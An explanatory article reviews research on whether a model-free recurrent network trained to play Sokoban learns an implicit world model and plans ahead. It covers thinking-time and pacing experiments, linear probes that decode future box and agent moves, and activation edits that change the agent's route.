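# Implicit world models in recurrent agents trained without a model

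## Sokoban, model-free training and the recurrent agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by rewarding it for the results of its actions. At each step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number as its reward. Over millions of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. In model-free training, the algorithm relies on reward alone. The agent is not given the rules of its environment, and no part of it is designed to predict what the environment will do next.

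Some model-free agents seem to learn to predict the consequences of their actions. In tasks where one careless move can cause failure ten moves later, foresight earns reward, so training may produce it. An implicit world model is information about how the environment responds to actions, held in a network that was never given a model or required to output one. The best-studied case is a small neural network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced this type of network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* and found that it behaved as if it planned ahead. However, a large enough set of learned rules of thumb might produce much the same behaviour. Deciding between these explanations requires examining the network's internals, which in turn requires knowing how it learns, how Sokoban works and how the network's parts fit together.

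### Learning from reward alone

A policy maps what the agent has observed to a probability for each available action. A value function estimates how much future reward the agent will collect if it follows its current policy. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. In Sokoban, this includes predicting where a box will land when the agent pushes it right.

The Sokoban agents learn the first two together. The quantity they try to increase is the return,

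$$G_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t} R_{t'}$$

where $R_{t'}$ is the reward at time $t'$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. All the Sokoban networks described here use $\gamma = 0.97$, so a reward thirty moves away counts for about 40 percent of its face value. After each stretch of play the algorithm changes the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

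$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is an estimate of the return that followed action $a_t$, $v_t$ is the value function's forecast of that return, and $\pi_\theta(a_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action. The action becomes more likely if the estimated return was higher than the forecast, and less likely if it was lower. The formula never compares a predicted board with a real one. The value function forecasts only a single number, which a network could in principle get roughly right without representing where any box will go.

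Model-based methods run a planning algorithm on a transition model. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019), learns a model of its environment's dynamics and chooses moves by tree search over that model's predictions. Unlike agents of this kind, a model-free agent has no component built to hold a model, so anyone who suspects that it contains a world model has to search for it.

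### The game, the levels and the reward

Sokoban takes place on a grid of floor and wall squares. In the version these studies use, the agent has a playable area of 8×8 squares and must push four boxes onto four targets. It moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square further, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. If that corner is not a target, the level is lost, although play continues until time runs out. Less obvious traps are also common. For example, a box on the nearest target may block the only corridor to another target.

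Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the puzzle. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving it. This result applies to boards of unlimited size, however, and implies little about any particular small board. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used A*, a classical search algorithm, to compute optimal solutions for levels of this size, taking between a few seconds and fifteen minutes per level on one processor. Small boards are a good test because there are far too many to memorise, and choosing moves for their immediate reward works badly on many of them.

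The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez and colleagues generated by program. Its "unfiltered" training set holds 900,000 levels. The "medium" set contains only levels that a smaller network of the same family failed ten times in a row with its memory wiped at every step, so that it could not carry any computation over from one move to the next. The 3,332 "hard" levels are those that a larger network, with its memory intact, failed to solve in ten attempts.

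The reward scheme goes back to Racanière, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Random play almost never solves a level, so a reward for success alone would leave the agent with nothing to learn from. They therefore broke it up:

- −0.1 for every time step, to encourage speed;
- +1 for pushing a box onto a target;
- −1 for pushing a box off a target, so that the agent cannot earn points by shoving one box on and off for ever;
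- +10 for solving the level.

Before discounting, an agent that solves a level in 30 moves and never takes a box off a target earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. One that places three boxes, gets the fourth stuck and runs into a 120-step limit earns 3 − 12 = −9. A fatal push therefore lowers the return far more than a few extra moves do.

The papers disagree about the per-step penalty in the Sokoban reward. Guez and colleagues give −0.01, although they say they follow the 2017 scheme, which uses −0.1. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) also gives −0.01, while Taufeeque and colleagues use −0.1. Some of the disagreement may come from a misprint that was copied from one paper to another.

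### DRC(3,3), step by step

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent unit that carries a state forward in time. At each update it computes numbers called gates, which control what enters and leaves that state. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, over an image and applies the same calculation at every position. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose internal connections are convolutions. DRC(D,N) has D ConvLSTM layers and runs the whole stack N times per move. Most of the research concerns DRC(3,3).

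At each move, the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained receives a 10×10 colour image with one pixel per square, covering the playable area and a ring of wall around it. An encoder of two convolutional layers turns the image into a 10×10 array with 32 numbers at each square. The encoder has no nonlinearity, so its two layers amount to a single linear filter.

The encoding then goes to all three ConvLSTM layers. Each layer combines it with its own state from the previous pass and with the output of the layer below. The first layer has no layer below it, so it uses the third layer's output from the previous pass. One pass through the three layers is a tick. DRC(3,3) runs three ticks per move with the same weights, which gives it nine layers of computation in sequence before acting. It keeps its state between moves, so work done on one move remains available on the next.

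The kernels are 3×3, so a convolution carries information only one square per layer. To move information faster, the network uses a shortcut called pool-and-inject. It takes the mean and maximum of each channel over the whole board, combines them linearly and passes the result to every square at the next tick. Guez and colleagues found that without the shortcut, the network learned more slowly at first but reached the same final performance. Removing the feedback from the last layer to the first did slightly more harm, increasing the variance between runs and slightly lowering the final score.

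After the third tick, an output head flattens the top layer's state into a list of 3,200 numbers, passes it through 256 hidden units, and produces a probability for each move and a value estimate. About 0.8 million of the network's 1.29 million weights are in this head, making it larger than the recurrent core, where any planning would have to happen.

#### The gates

Write $e_t$ for the encoded observation, $h_d^n$ for the output of layer $d$ at tick $n$ (its hidden state), and $c_d^n$ for the layer's internal store (its cell state). Every gate draws on the same inputs through its own weights. Leaving out pool-and-inject and a channel that marks the edge of the board,

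$$u = W_e * e_t + W_{h_1} * h_{d-1}^{n} + W_{h_2} * h_d^{n-1} + b$$

where $*$ is convolution. The gates are $i = \tanh(u_i)$, $j = \sigma(u_j)$, $f = \sigma(u_f)$ and $o = \tanh(u_o)$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. Then, with $\odot$ for multiplication square by square,

$$c_d^n = f \odot c_d^{n-1} + i \odot j, \qquad h_d^n = o \odot \tanh(c_d^n)$$

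The $i$ gate supplies new content, positive or negative, and $j$ sets how much of it enters the store. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old store remains. The output gate $o$ scales the store's output and can also flip its sign, because it uses $\tanh$ where a standard LSTM uses $\sigma$.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, tested which of these parts matter by replacing each with its average value. When they did this to the old cell state at the start of every move, performance fell by 21 percent. For the forget gate the loss was under 3 percent. With $i$, $j$, $o$ or the hidden state averaged out, the network solved nothing at all. They therefore work with a shorter version, in which $\mu$ is a constant:

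$$h_d^n \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j)$$

On this interpretation, the hidden state and the kernels $W_{h_2}$ that act on it carry most of the network's memory. A loss of 21 percent is not negligible, so the short form can help interpret the weights but cannot replace the network.

#### Why the hidden state has the shape of the board

The convolutions pad their input at the edges, so height and width never change, and nothing flattens the array before the output head. Each of the 32 channels in a layer is therefore a map with one number per square. Because the kernels apply the same weights everywhere, a channel that represents something at one square tends to represent the same thing at others. This layout suits Sokoban because the effect of a push depends only on adjacent squares. The obvious place for the network to store a fact about a square's future is the same position in the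 hidden state.

Training does not guarantee that a channel's activations line up exactly with the squares they represent. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that channels in their network were offset from the board by a few squares, and they had to measure each offset to align them.

#### Two different networks

The two groups that studied the internals of DRC(3,3) examined different networks. Both groups trained on the unfiltered Boxoban levels with the IMPALA learning algorithm, but much else differs.

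| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 8×8 grid, a symbolic code for the seven possible contents of a square | 10×10 colour image, outer wall included |
| Training | 250 million steps | 2 billion steps |
| Actions | four directions, or stay put | four directions |
| Unseen unfiltered levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |

In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues analyse the network from their 2024 paper. A detail that one group established, such as the role of a particular channel, may not hold in the other group's network. When both groups report the same finding, their agreement is more persuasive because the networks differ in input and training.

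### Reading and editing activations

Both groups rely on linear probes. A probe is a linear classifier that takes some of the network's activations $g$ and computes a score $w_k \cdot g$ for each possible answer $k$. For example, a probe can predict which way, if any, the agent will next push a box off a certain square. There are five possible answers (four directions and "never"), and Bush and colleagues' smallest probes use only the 32 cell-state numbers at that square, so they have 160 weights. Researchers run the agent on many levels, record what it does, and fit the weights to those records. A probe this small has little capacity to compute the answer itself. Bush and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, because if that probe predicts the answer just as well, the result is not evidence about the network.

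Even a good probe shows only that the information is present. It may be a by-product that nothing downstream reads, or it may merely correlate with whatever does drive the behaviour. To find out, one has to change the activations and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) make the smallest edit that lifts the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

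where $p$ is the probe's weight vector for the answer they want to impose. If they write "up" into a square where the network had "left", and the box then goes up, the network was using that information.

A probe can be much better for predicting what an agent will do than for changing it. One of their probes, for the box that the agent will move next, reached an F1 score of 74 percent (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds). Edits along that probe changed the agent's behaviour as intended in only 5.5 percent of cases. But a failed edit is weaker evidence about whether the agent uses the information than a successful one, because the edit may be too small to matter or large enough to disrupt the network. If it changes only one square, the neighbouring squares may also still encode the old plan.

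### Planning, plan and search

Older definitions in reinforcement learning require a planning agent to consult an explicit world model, which rules out model-free agents by definition. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement and count an agent as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), predicts their consequences by any means to evaluate them, and lets the plans influence its actions.

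Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) use different criteria, defining a plan as only a sequence of future actions. The network "causally represents" a plan if a simple model, such as a linear probe, can decode it from the activations and editing those activations changes the actions accordingly. Their definition of search is stricter, requiring the network to generate several full or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the plan with the highest value.

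Suppose a network builds a single route for a box, detects that the route hits a wall, and repairs it. By the first definition, it is planning. By the second, it has a plan but does not search, because it never compared that plan with a rival. A network that stored a route and followed it without any evaluation would also have a plan, but Bush and colleagues would not call that planning. These different definitions explain some of the apparent disagreement between the groups. Bush and colleagues see a strong resemblance between the Sokoban network's planning and a search that runs from boxes and targets at once, while Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not search. Some of the disagreement is also about evidence, because the 2024 team looked for a stored value for each plan and did not find one.

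In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) list what a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic for choosing which states to explore, and a value function for choosing the winning plan. Only the transition model describes what the agent's actions do. Neither group's definition requires the transition model to be a separate part that could serve some other goal, so a network could meet either definition with its knowledge of the rules spread through the same weights as its rules of thumb.

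## Behaviour that suggested the agent was planning

Guez and colleagues studied their agent's behaviour without examining its internals. They questioned definitions of planning that require an explicit model. If a deep network were trained to copy a planning algorithm's choices almost perfectly, it would show the same foresight without ever running the algorithm, and it would seem odd to insist that it was not planning in any sense. They therefore defined planning by three effects. A planning agent should cope with situations it has never met, and its results should improve when it has more time to think. It should also learn from fairly little data, because the rules of chess, for example, are easier to learn than the value of every position.

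### New levels, more boxes and small training sets

Guez and colleagues tested seven kinds of network on unfiltered Sokoban levels kept out of the training set, to see how well the agent coped with new situations.

| Network | Levels solved after 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM | 5% | 74% |
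| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 12% | 56% |

The ResNet and the CNN are convolutional networks with no memory between moves. I2A, the imagination-augmented agent from 2017, runs a learned model forward and passes the results to its policy. ATreeC has a search tree built into its structure, and the value iteration network (VIN) has a form of dynamic programming built into its own. The flat LSTM has a memory, but its state is a list of numbers that isn't arranged like the board.

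Every network designed around a planning procedure scored lower than the two plain convolutional ones. Part of I2A's deficit comes from the set-up, since its designers had reported 90 percent with a model they trained beforehand and with freshly generated levels. The ResNet solves 96 percent of these levels even though it cannot carry a plan from one move to the next, so a high score on unfiltered Sokoban is weak evidence that DRC(3,3) does anything a ResNet cannot.

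The agent can also score well without running the same weights several times per move, the feature of the DRC that most resembles an iterative algorithm. A DRC(9,1), which has nine different layers that each run once, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) but ended up about as good. After training on medium levels, it scored 94 percent on levels of that difficulty, compared with 91.5 percent for DRC(3,3). A single layer that ran nine times did worse than either.

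Guez and colleagues also tested the agents, which had trained with four boxes, on boards of the same size with up to seven. With seven boxes, performance fell by only 3.5 percent for DRC(3,3) and by 18.5 percent for the smaller DRC(1,1). I2A's performance had fallen by 34 percent in a similar test two years earlier.

To test data efficiency, Guez and colleagues cut the training set from 900,000 levels to 10,000 and then to 1,000. With 10,000 levels, the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1). The larger network therefore generalised better, though one might expect it to memorise more. With only 1,000 levels, the networks solved a smaller share even of the levels they trained on. The researchers suspect that such a small set has too few easy levels to prepare an agent for the difficult ones.

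These tests make it very unlikely that the network memorised whole boards, but they are weaker evidence against it using rules of thumb. Corners, corridors and boxes against walls recur on every board, and a convolutional network applies what it has learned about them at every square. A few thousand levels may contain enough examples for the network to learn such rules, and adding three more boxes mostly adds more of the same patterns.

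### Extra time before the first move

The best known of the three tests gave the agent extra thinking time. On a thinking step, the agent sees the same board again and its move has no effect. The network still updates its hidden state, so it gets more computation but no new information. Guez and colleagues forced up to ten thinking steps at the start of each episode, using five trained networks and 5,000 medium-difficulty levels. The DRC networks solved about 5 percent more levels. A flat LSTM did not improve, so memory that persists between moves is not enough to produce the effect.

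Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, an early version of their team's 2024 paper, repeated the experiment on 50,000 medium levels. They gave their DRC(3,3) between 0 and 16 thinking steps, each an extra showing of the first observation. It solved 76.6 percent of the levels with no thinking steps and peaked at 81.3 percent with six, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. In the later paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the same gain to ten repeats of the first observation rather than six. They may have confused the number with the maximum that Guez and colleagues used.

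The net gain combines improvements on some levels with losses on others. With six thinking steps, the network newly solved 6.87 percent of all levels and newly failed 2.23 percent. It still solved another 19 percent but with a higher return, usually because it took fewer moves, and another 5 percent with a lower return. Nothing changed on about half of all levels.

Without thinking steps, the network makes a greedy mistake on many of the levels that it solves with them. In one level, it first pushes the nearest convenient box one square to the right. By the time it has dealt with the next box, a third can no longer reach its target. With six thinking steps, it starts with a different box and solves the level. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues looked for the same pattern across all levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but failed without any. On these levels, thinking time made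 the network slower to place the first three boxes and quicker to place the fourth. The result for the fourth box is weaker evidence, because failed attempts usually don't place a fourth box. Averaged over all levels, the network placed every box sooner with thinking time.

Levels that the network needed more thinking steps to solve had longer optimal solutions on average. DRC(1,1) also solved more levels when given thinking steps, but the optimal solutions to those additional levels were not longer than the rest.

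Most of the effect appeared within the first 70 million of the 2 billion training steps. It grew a little until about 200 million, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. Meanwhile the network kept getting better at the game without any thinking steps, solving 47.9 percent of medium levels after 100 million training steps and 76.6 percent at the end. So the later training mostly improved what the network could do without extra time at the start. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest this happened because its heuristics improved and it learned to take the time it needed during play.

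### Pacing

On some levels the agent walks about before it touches a box. In one example it goes down, up, down again and back, then solves the puzzle. When it is given six thinking steps at the start, it goes straight to the first box and plays the same solution.

This behaviour is strange for an agent that loses 0.1 points with every move. Six wasted moves lose it 0.6 points and, with a discount factor of 0.97, also reduce the present value of every later reward by about a sixth. Training should remove such a habit unless it has some benefit. The agent gets 10 points for finishing a level, so a detour can be worthwhile if it prevents enough fatal pushes.

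Garriga-Alonso and colleagues counted a cycle whenever the agent returned to an earlier position without touching a box. They found 13,702 cycles on the medium levels, and most began within the first five moves, when a hasty push can do the most damage. Six forced thinking steps at the start of the level removed about 75 percent of these early cycles, and about 60 percent for DRC(1,1).

They also intervened in the middle of levels, making the agent stand still for N thinking steps when it was about to start a cycle of N moves. In at least 60 percent of levels, it then followed exactly the same path as it had without the intervention for at least 30 moves, the median length of a solution in the training set. In 82 percent of cases, it did not begin another cycle during the next N moves. Standing still therefore had much the same effect as walking in a circle, which would be hard to explain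 if the agent needed to visit those squares.

The experiment shows that a cycle is useful mainly for the computation that happens during it, but not what that computation consists of. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a short account of the research for a wider audience, therefore claims more than the experiment supports when it concludes that the result "confirms that the network uses these cycles to formulate a plan".

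In a further experiment, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues varied the penalty for waiting. Their original network had no action for staying put, so they trained new networks with a no-op action for 800 million steps each. The penalty for a no-op was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, while the penalty for a move was always 0.1. The networks used no-ops more often when the penalty was smaller, but the total number of steps spent in cycles, including no-ops, stayed roughly constant and if anything fell slightly. The total should have risen if the smaller penalty had only led to more idling. Instead, the networks replaced much of their walking with waiting, which suggests that they needed a fairly stable number of extra steps and took them in the way that was penalised least.

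The experiment has some limitations. The share of medium levels solved ranged from 60 to 70 percent across the networks. The researchers call this similar performance, but the difference is about twice the size of the thinking-time effect. The networks also still walked in circles sometimes when waiting was penalised less than moving, and the researchers accept that a small fraction of cycles is probably accidental.

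It is also unclear whether the network in any sense decides to pause. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained a probe to detect from the activations whether the agent was in a cycle. The probe reached an F1 score of 31 percent, against 12.8 percent for a rule that always predicts a cycle, and they concluded from this that the network probably does not represent its own pacing. Perhaps the agent wanders until a push looks good enough. Training would still reinforce the wandering if the delayed pushes turned out better.

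### What learned heuristics would predict

All of this behaviour fits an agent that plans, but heuristics could also explain it. A heuristic here is a learned rule that maps a pattern on the board to a preference for a move, without representing the moves that come after it. Heuristics in a recurrent convolutional network need not be instantaneous, so behaviour that improves with time is not necessarily planning.

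A network could make fewer greedy mistakes after a few thinking steps, and benefit from walking in circles at the start, without ever holding a sequence of future moves. For example, it could mark the squares where a box would be stuck for good. It would mark the corners on its first pass. On later passes it would extend the marks, one square at a time, along any wall with no target beside it, until they covered the whole dead edge. The marks would encode something about how boxes behave, and a policy that avoided pushing boxes onto marked squares would improve with each pass.

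The link between thinking time and solution length does not distinguish this network from a planner. The pool-and-inject shortcut reaches the whole board at once but carries only a summary of each channel. To trace a route square by square, the network must use its convolutions, which reach one square per layer. Either a long route or a long chain of marks may therefore take several moves to trace across the board.

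Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared the DRC with A*, a search algorithm that explores positions in order of promise. The number of positions A* expands measures how much searching it needed to solve a level. They guided it with a simple estimate, the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target. If the DRC searched in a similar way, levels on which A* expands many positions should also need many thinking steps. The researchers found only a weak correlation, which was noisy for small numbers of steps. They suggest that the network has different heuristics from the ones they gave A*, which would make different levels hard for it. This is reasonable, since the number of positions A* expands depends heavily on how good the estimate is. The result is therefore evidence against a search that resembles this particular A*, but tells us little about other kinds.

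The limits of the thinking-time effect also bear on whether the network was planning. Search algorithms can usually solve more levels when given more time. Guez and colleagues ran Levin Tree Search, an explicit search guided by a DRC(1,1), on the hard levels, and it solved 94 percent in ten hours. Their DRC(9,1) solved 80 percent in under 48 minutes. In the replication, by contrast, the gain from thinking stopped at about six steps on ordinary boards, although one larger puzzle needed 128. A search that keeps the best plan it has found should also not lose levels it could already solve when given more time, but the network lost 2.23 percent. Heuristics that settle after a few passes would produce a plateau like this, but so would a planner that has little memory and sometimes overwrites a good plan with a bad one.

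Some failures look more like rules of thumb than planning. On one medium level, the agent pushes a box onto a target, removes it to make room for a second box, and then keeps swapping the two endlessly. Each push makes sense for that box alone. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report that such cases are rare and that the agent usually copes when boxes depend on one another, so the example shows a weakness in the agent's method but does not identify the method.

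Their comparison with a ResNet further weakens the behavioural case. At the end of training, DRC(3,3) solved 42.8 percent of hard levels and the ResNet only 26.2 percent, even though the ResNet had more than twice as many parameters. But copies of the two networks saved during training that did equally well on unfiltered levels also did about equally well on medium and hard ones. The DRC's final lead on hard levels therefore reflected its better overall performance rather than a specific advantage on puzzles that demand foresight. Either hard levels do not require anything special that recurrence provides, or the ResNet also plans, within the layers of a single pass.

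The two explanations differ much more in what they predict about the hidden state. If the network plans, its activations should encode moves that it will make many steps later, and these encoded moves should change during thinking steps, before the agent has moved. Replacing one stored route with another should make the agent push a box along the new route. If the network relies on the heuristics described above, its activations should encode features of the current board and a preference for the next move, and editing them should have little influence on later moves except through the board positions that result. Behavioural tests cannot check these predictions, so Bush and colleagues examined the activations. They describe their results as "the first mechanistic evidence" that model-free agents can learn to plan.

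## How the hidden state represents future moves

Bush and colleagues trained probes to read the agent's later moves from its activations, followed the decoded moves from tick to tick, and then edited them to see whether the agent would change its route. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on their own network with harder levels. The following year, they found they could read most of the same information from single channels, without a probe.

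### Reading future moves from one square

Bush and colleagues expected the network to store its plan square by square, so they defined two concepts for every square on the board. Agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Both concepts have five possible values, the four directions and "never", which means the event will not happen again before the episode ends.

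These values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers labelled each board after the episode had ended. The labels also change during play. If the agent is about to push a box rightward across squares A and B, both squares have the label "right". After the first push, A's label becomes "never", unless the agent will later push another box off it.

Bush and colleagues trained probes that read a single square (1x1) and larger ones, with 1,440 weights, that also read the eight squares around it (3x3). They trained separate probes for each of the three layers, using the cell state after the last tick of each move. They used 3,000 episodes for training and another 1,000 on new levels for testing. The baseline probes have the same shape but read the symbolic board instead of the cell state.

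On most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe could be very accurate without finding a single future move. The researchers therefore used macro F1, which computes an F1 score for each of the five answers and gives all five equal weight. Averaging their class-by-class scores gives these values, in percent:

| Probe input | Agent approach, 1x1 | Agent approach, 3x3 | Box push, 1x1 | Box push, 3x3 |
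|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 80.2 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Layer 2 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 93.5 | 94.7 |
| Layer 3 | 85.2 | 89.6 | 87.4 | 93.9 |
| Raw board | 22.6 | 46.2 | 25.4 | 52.3 |

The 1x1 baseline scores zero on "up", "down" and "left" for both concepts, which is unsurprising since the contents of one square reveal almost nothing about which way a box will leave it. The 3x3 baseline, which includes adjacent walls and boxes, does better but remains far behind.

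The comparison somewhat favors the cell state, which can hold information from anywhere on the board at each square, while the baseline is limited to a small patch. The results therefore show that the network has computed something about the wider board and stored the answer in a simple form at the right square. They do not show how the network computed the answer or whether it uses it.

The 3x3 probes do only slightly better than the 1x1 probes, so Bush and colleagues conclude that the information is at the matching square. The difference ranges from about 1 to 8 points and is largest in the first layer. Channel offsets like those in the other group's network would explain the difference, because 3x3 probes also read the neighbouring squares.

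The researchers also tried simpler labels, which record whether the agent will step onto a square or push a box off it, but not in which direction. Probes scored only slightly higher on these, so the network represents the directions as well as the squares.

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed paths from boxes to targets, and often a complete solution early in the episode. Many of these plans contained mistakes, but nearly all of the mistakes disappeared on later moves. The boxes' routes had far fewer mistakes than the agent's path, where most errors were in the walks between pushes.

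Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained probes for almost the same two concepts, but their agent-direction probe predicts which way the agent will leave a square rather than how it will arrive. Each probe takes as input the 192 numbers that make up the hidden and cell states of all three layers at a square. They trained and tested the probes on hard Boxoban levels, leaving out the first five moves of each episode because the plan was still forming. The box-direction probe reached an F1 score of 86.4 percent and the agent-direction probe 72.3 percent.

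The box-direction probe also predicted over 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Most training levels take fewer than 50 moves to solve. The 90 percent figure seems to count only pushes that happened. The F1 score is lower, possibly because it also penalises the probe for predicting pushes that never happened. The probe could not make these predictions from marks on squares where a box would get stuck, because such marks do not indicate which way a box will leave an ordinary square dozens of moves later.

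### How the plan changes with more computation

If thinking steps help because the network uses them to plan, the decoded plan should improve during those steps. Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 ticks before its first move. They applied the 1x1 probes after every tick, and the macro F1 score rose over the 15 ticks for both concepts in all three layers.

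A higher score here means that the decoded plan better matches what the agent goes on to do. An agent that settled on a push that loses the level and kept to it would also score well, so a higher score does not imply a better plan. To link the change in the plan to success, Bush and colleagues built levels around a corridor with a single entrance. The entrance square holds a target with a box next to it, and a second box and target are at the far end. The agent starts beside the first box and can earn an immediate reward by pushing it onto the entrance target, but the box then blocks the corridor and the level is lost.

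The agent needed more thinking time for longer corridors. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. In the examples with the longest corridors, the decoded plan initially includes the fatal push. During the thinking steps, a path for the agent extends backwards from the far box towards the entrance. When the path reaches the target at the entrance, the plan changes to moving the first box out of the way.

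Spreading marks could also take longer in longer corridors, but the probes decoded a route here. This evidence is only suggestive, because it consists of a few selected examples and because a probe with five possible outputs represents whatever it detects as arrows.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found a similar improvement on standard levels. The box-direction probe's F1 score rose with more thinking steps, and so did the plan's length, which they measured by adding up the lengths of the unbroken chains of predicted moves that start at boxes.

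They then used the same probe to study the agent when it paces in cycles without touching a box. They compared each step in a cycle with a step at the same time in a randomly chosen episode where the agent was not pacing, because plans differ a great deal between the start and end of a level. At the start of a cycle, the probe's F1 score was 51.1 percent, compared with 68.1 percent at the matching steps. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. The plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during cycles and by 1.37 otherwise.

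The agent therefore tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan then improves faster than usual. This may be partly because a poor plan has more room to improve. The two distributions also overlap, which Taufeeque and colleagues take as a sign that some cycles are accidental. But these measurements give some indication of what the network computes while the agent walks in circles, which the behavioural experiments did not.

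Bush and colleagues also checked when the plan appears during training. They saved a copy of the network after every million training steps, up to 50 million, and trained new probes for each copy. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each copy could solve with five thinking steps but not without them. This count rose as the probes got better at decoding future moves, and copies benefited reliably from thinking time only once the probes could decode those moves fairly well. Copies whose plans improved more between the first and the fifteenth tick also gained more from thinking time. Many of the network's abilities develop during this period, so the timing alone is weak evidence that one depends on the other. The link between plan improvement and the gain from thinking is more specific, although general progress could explain some of it.

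### Changing the route

To test whether the decoded plan drives behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without interference, the agent takes the short route. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, all boxes and targets lie in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by either route. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes already stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along either route. They drew 25 levels of each type and used rotation and reflection to make eight versions of every level, which gave 200 levels per type.

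The researchers edited the cell state $g$ at a square $(x,y)$ by adding the probe's weight vector for the answer they wanted:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They added the vector for "never" at the squares of the short route on every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route, and stopped once the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with vectors from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar size. The success rates, in percent, are averages over five probes:

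| Edited layer | Agent route, trained probe | Agent route, random probe | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, around 30 percent of the time in five of the six cases, though success rates varied widely between individual probes. Each level has only two obvious routes, so an edit that merely disrupts the short one may send the agent down the other. This makes the first-layer result for boxes less impressive, since the trained probe beat the random one by only 25 percentage points. In the third layer, the gap was 76 points, too large for disruption to explain.

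The strength of the edit also mattered, because weak edits did not change the plan enough and very strong ones took the activations outside their normal range. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors and used only direction vectors, the success rate fell much further for agent routes than for box routes, though it fell for both. They suggest that the network plans the two differently, with the agent's path depending more on which squares to avoid.

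The researchers also used edits to improve the agent's play in another 200 levels based on the blocked corridor, none of which the agent solved without thinking time. They added either the vector for the agent stepping into the corridor or the vector for pushing the first box out of the way. Both edits enabled the agent to solve levels it otherwise failed, but their success depended on the layer. In the second layer, edits to the agent's path often worked, while edits to the box's route did no better than random ones. In the third layer, the box edits were much more successful than the agent edits. The probes can decode both concepts in every layer, but the layers do not all use them in the same way.

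Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) considered hand-made levels too easy a test, because few require long-term planning. They applied their minimal edit at arbitrary moments on hard Boxoban levels, and also set the scores for the other answers to zero. The agent's action changed as intended in 49.3 percent of cases for box directions, but in only 7.1 percent for agent directions.

Many of the failed box edits would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end, such as against a wall it could not leave. The researchers therefore also calculated a best-case score, for which they tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious dead end. On this measure, box-direction edits succeeded in 82.5 percent of cases and agent-direction edits in 20.7 percent. Allowing three attempts makes the score lenient, but the probe for the next box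 to move, which had little effect on behaviour, still reached only 15.1 percent. The box-direction result is therefore far above what three attempts with an ineffective probe would produce, while the agent-direction result is only slightly above it.

Even successful edits often had only a temporary effect. Once the researchers stopped steering the network towards a worse plan, it usually formed a better one and followed that. They suspect this happened because they had edited the hidden state only at the square where the box or agent stood.

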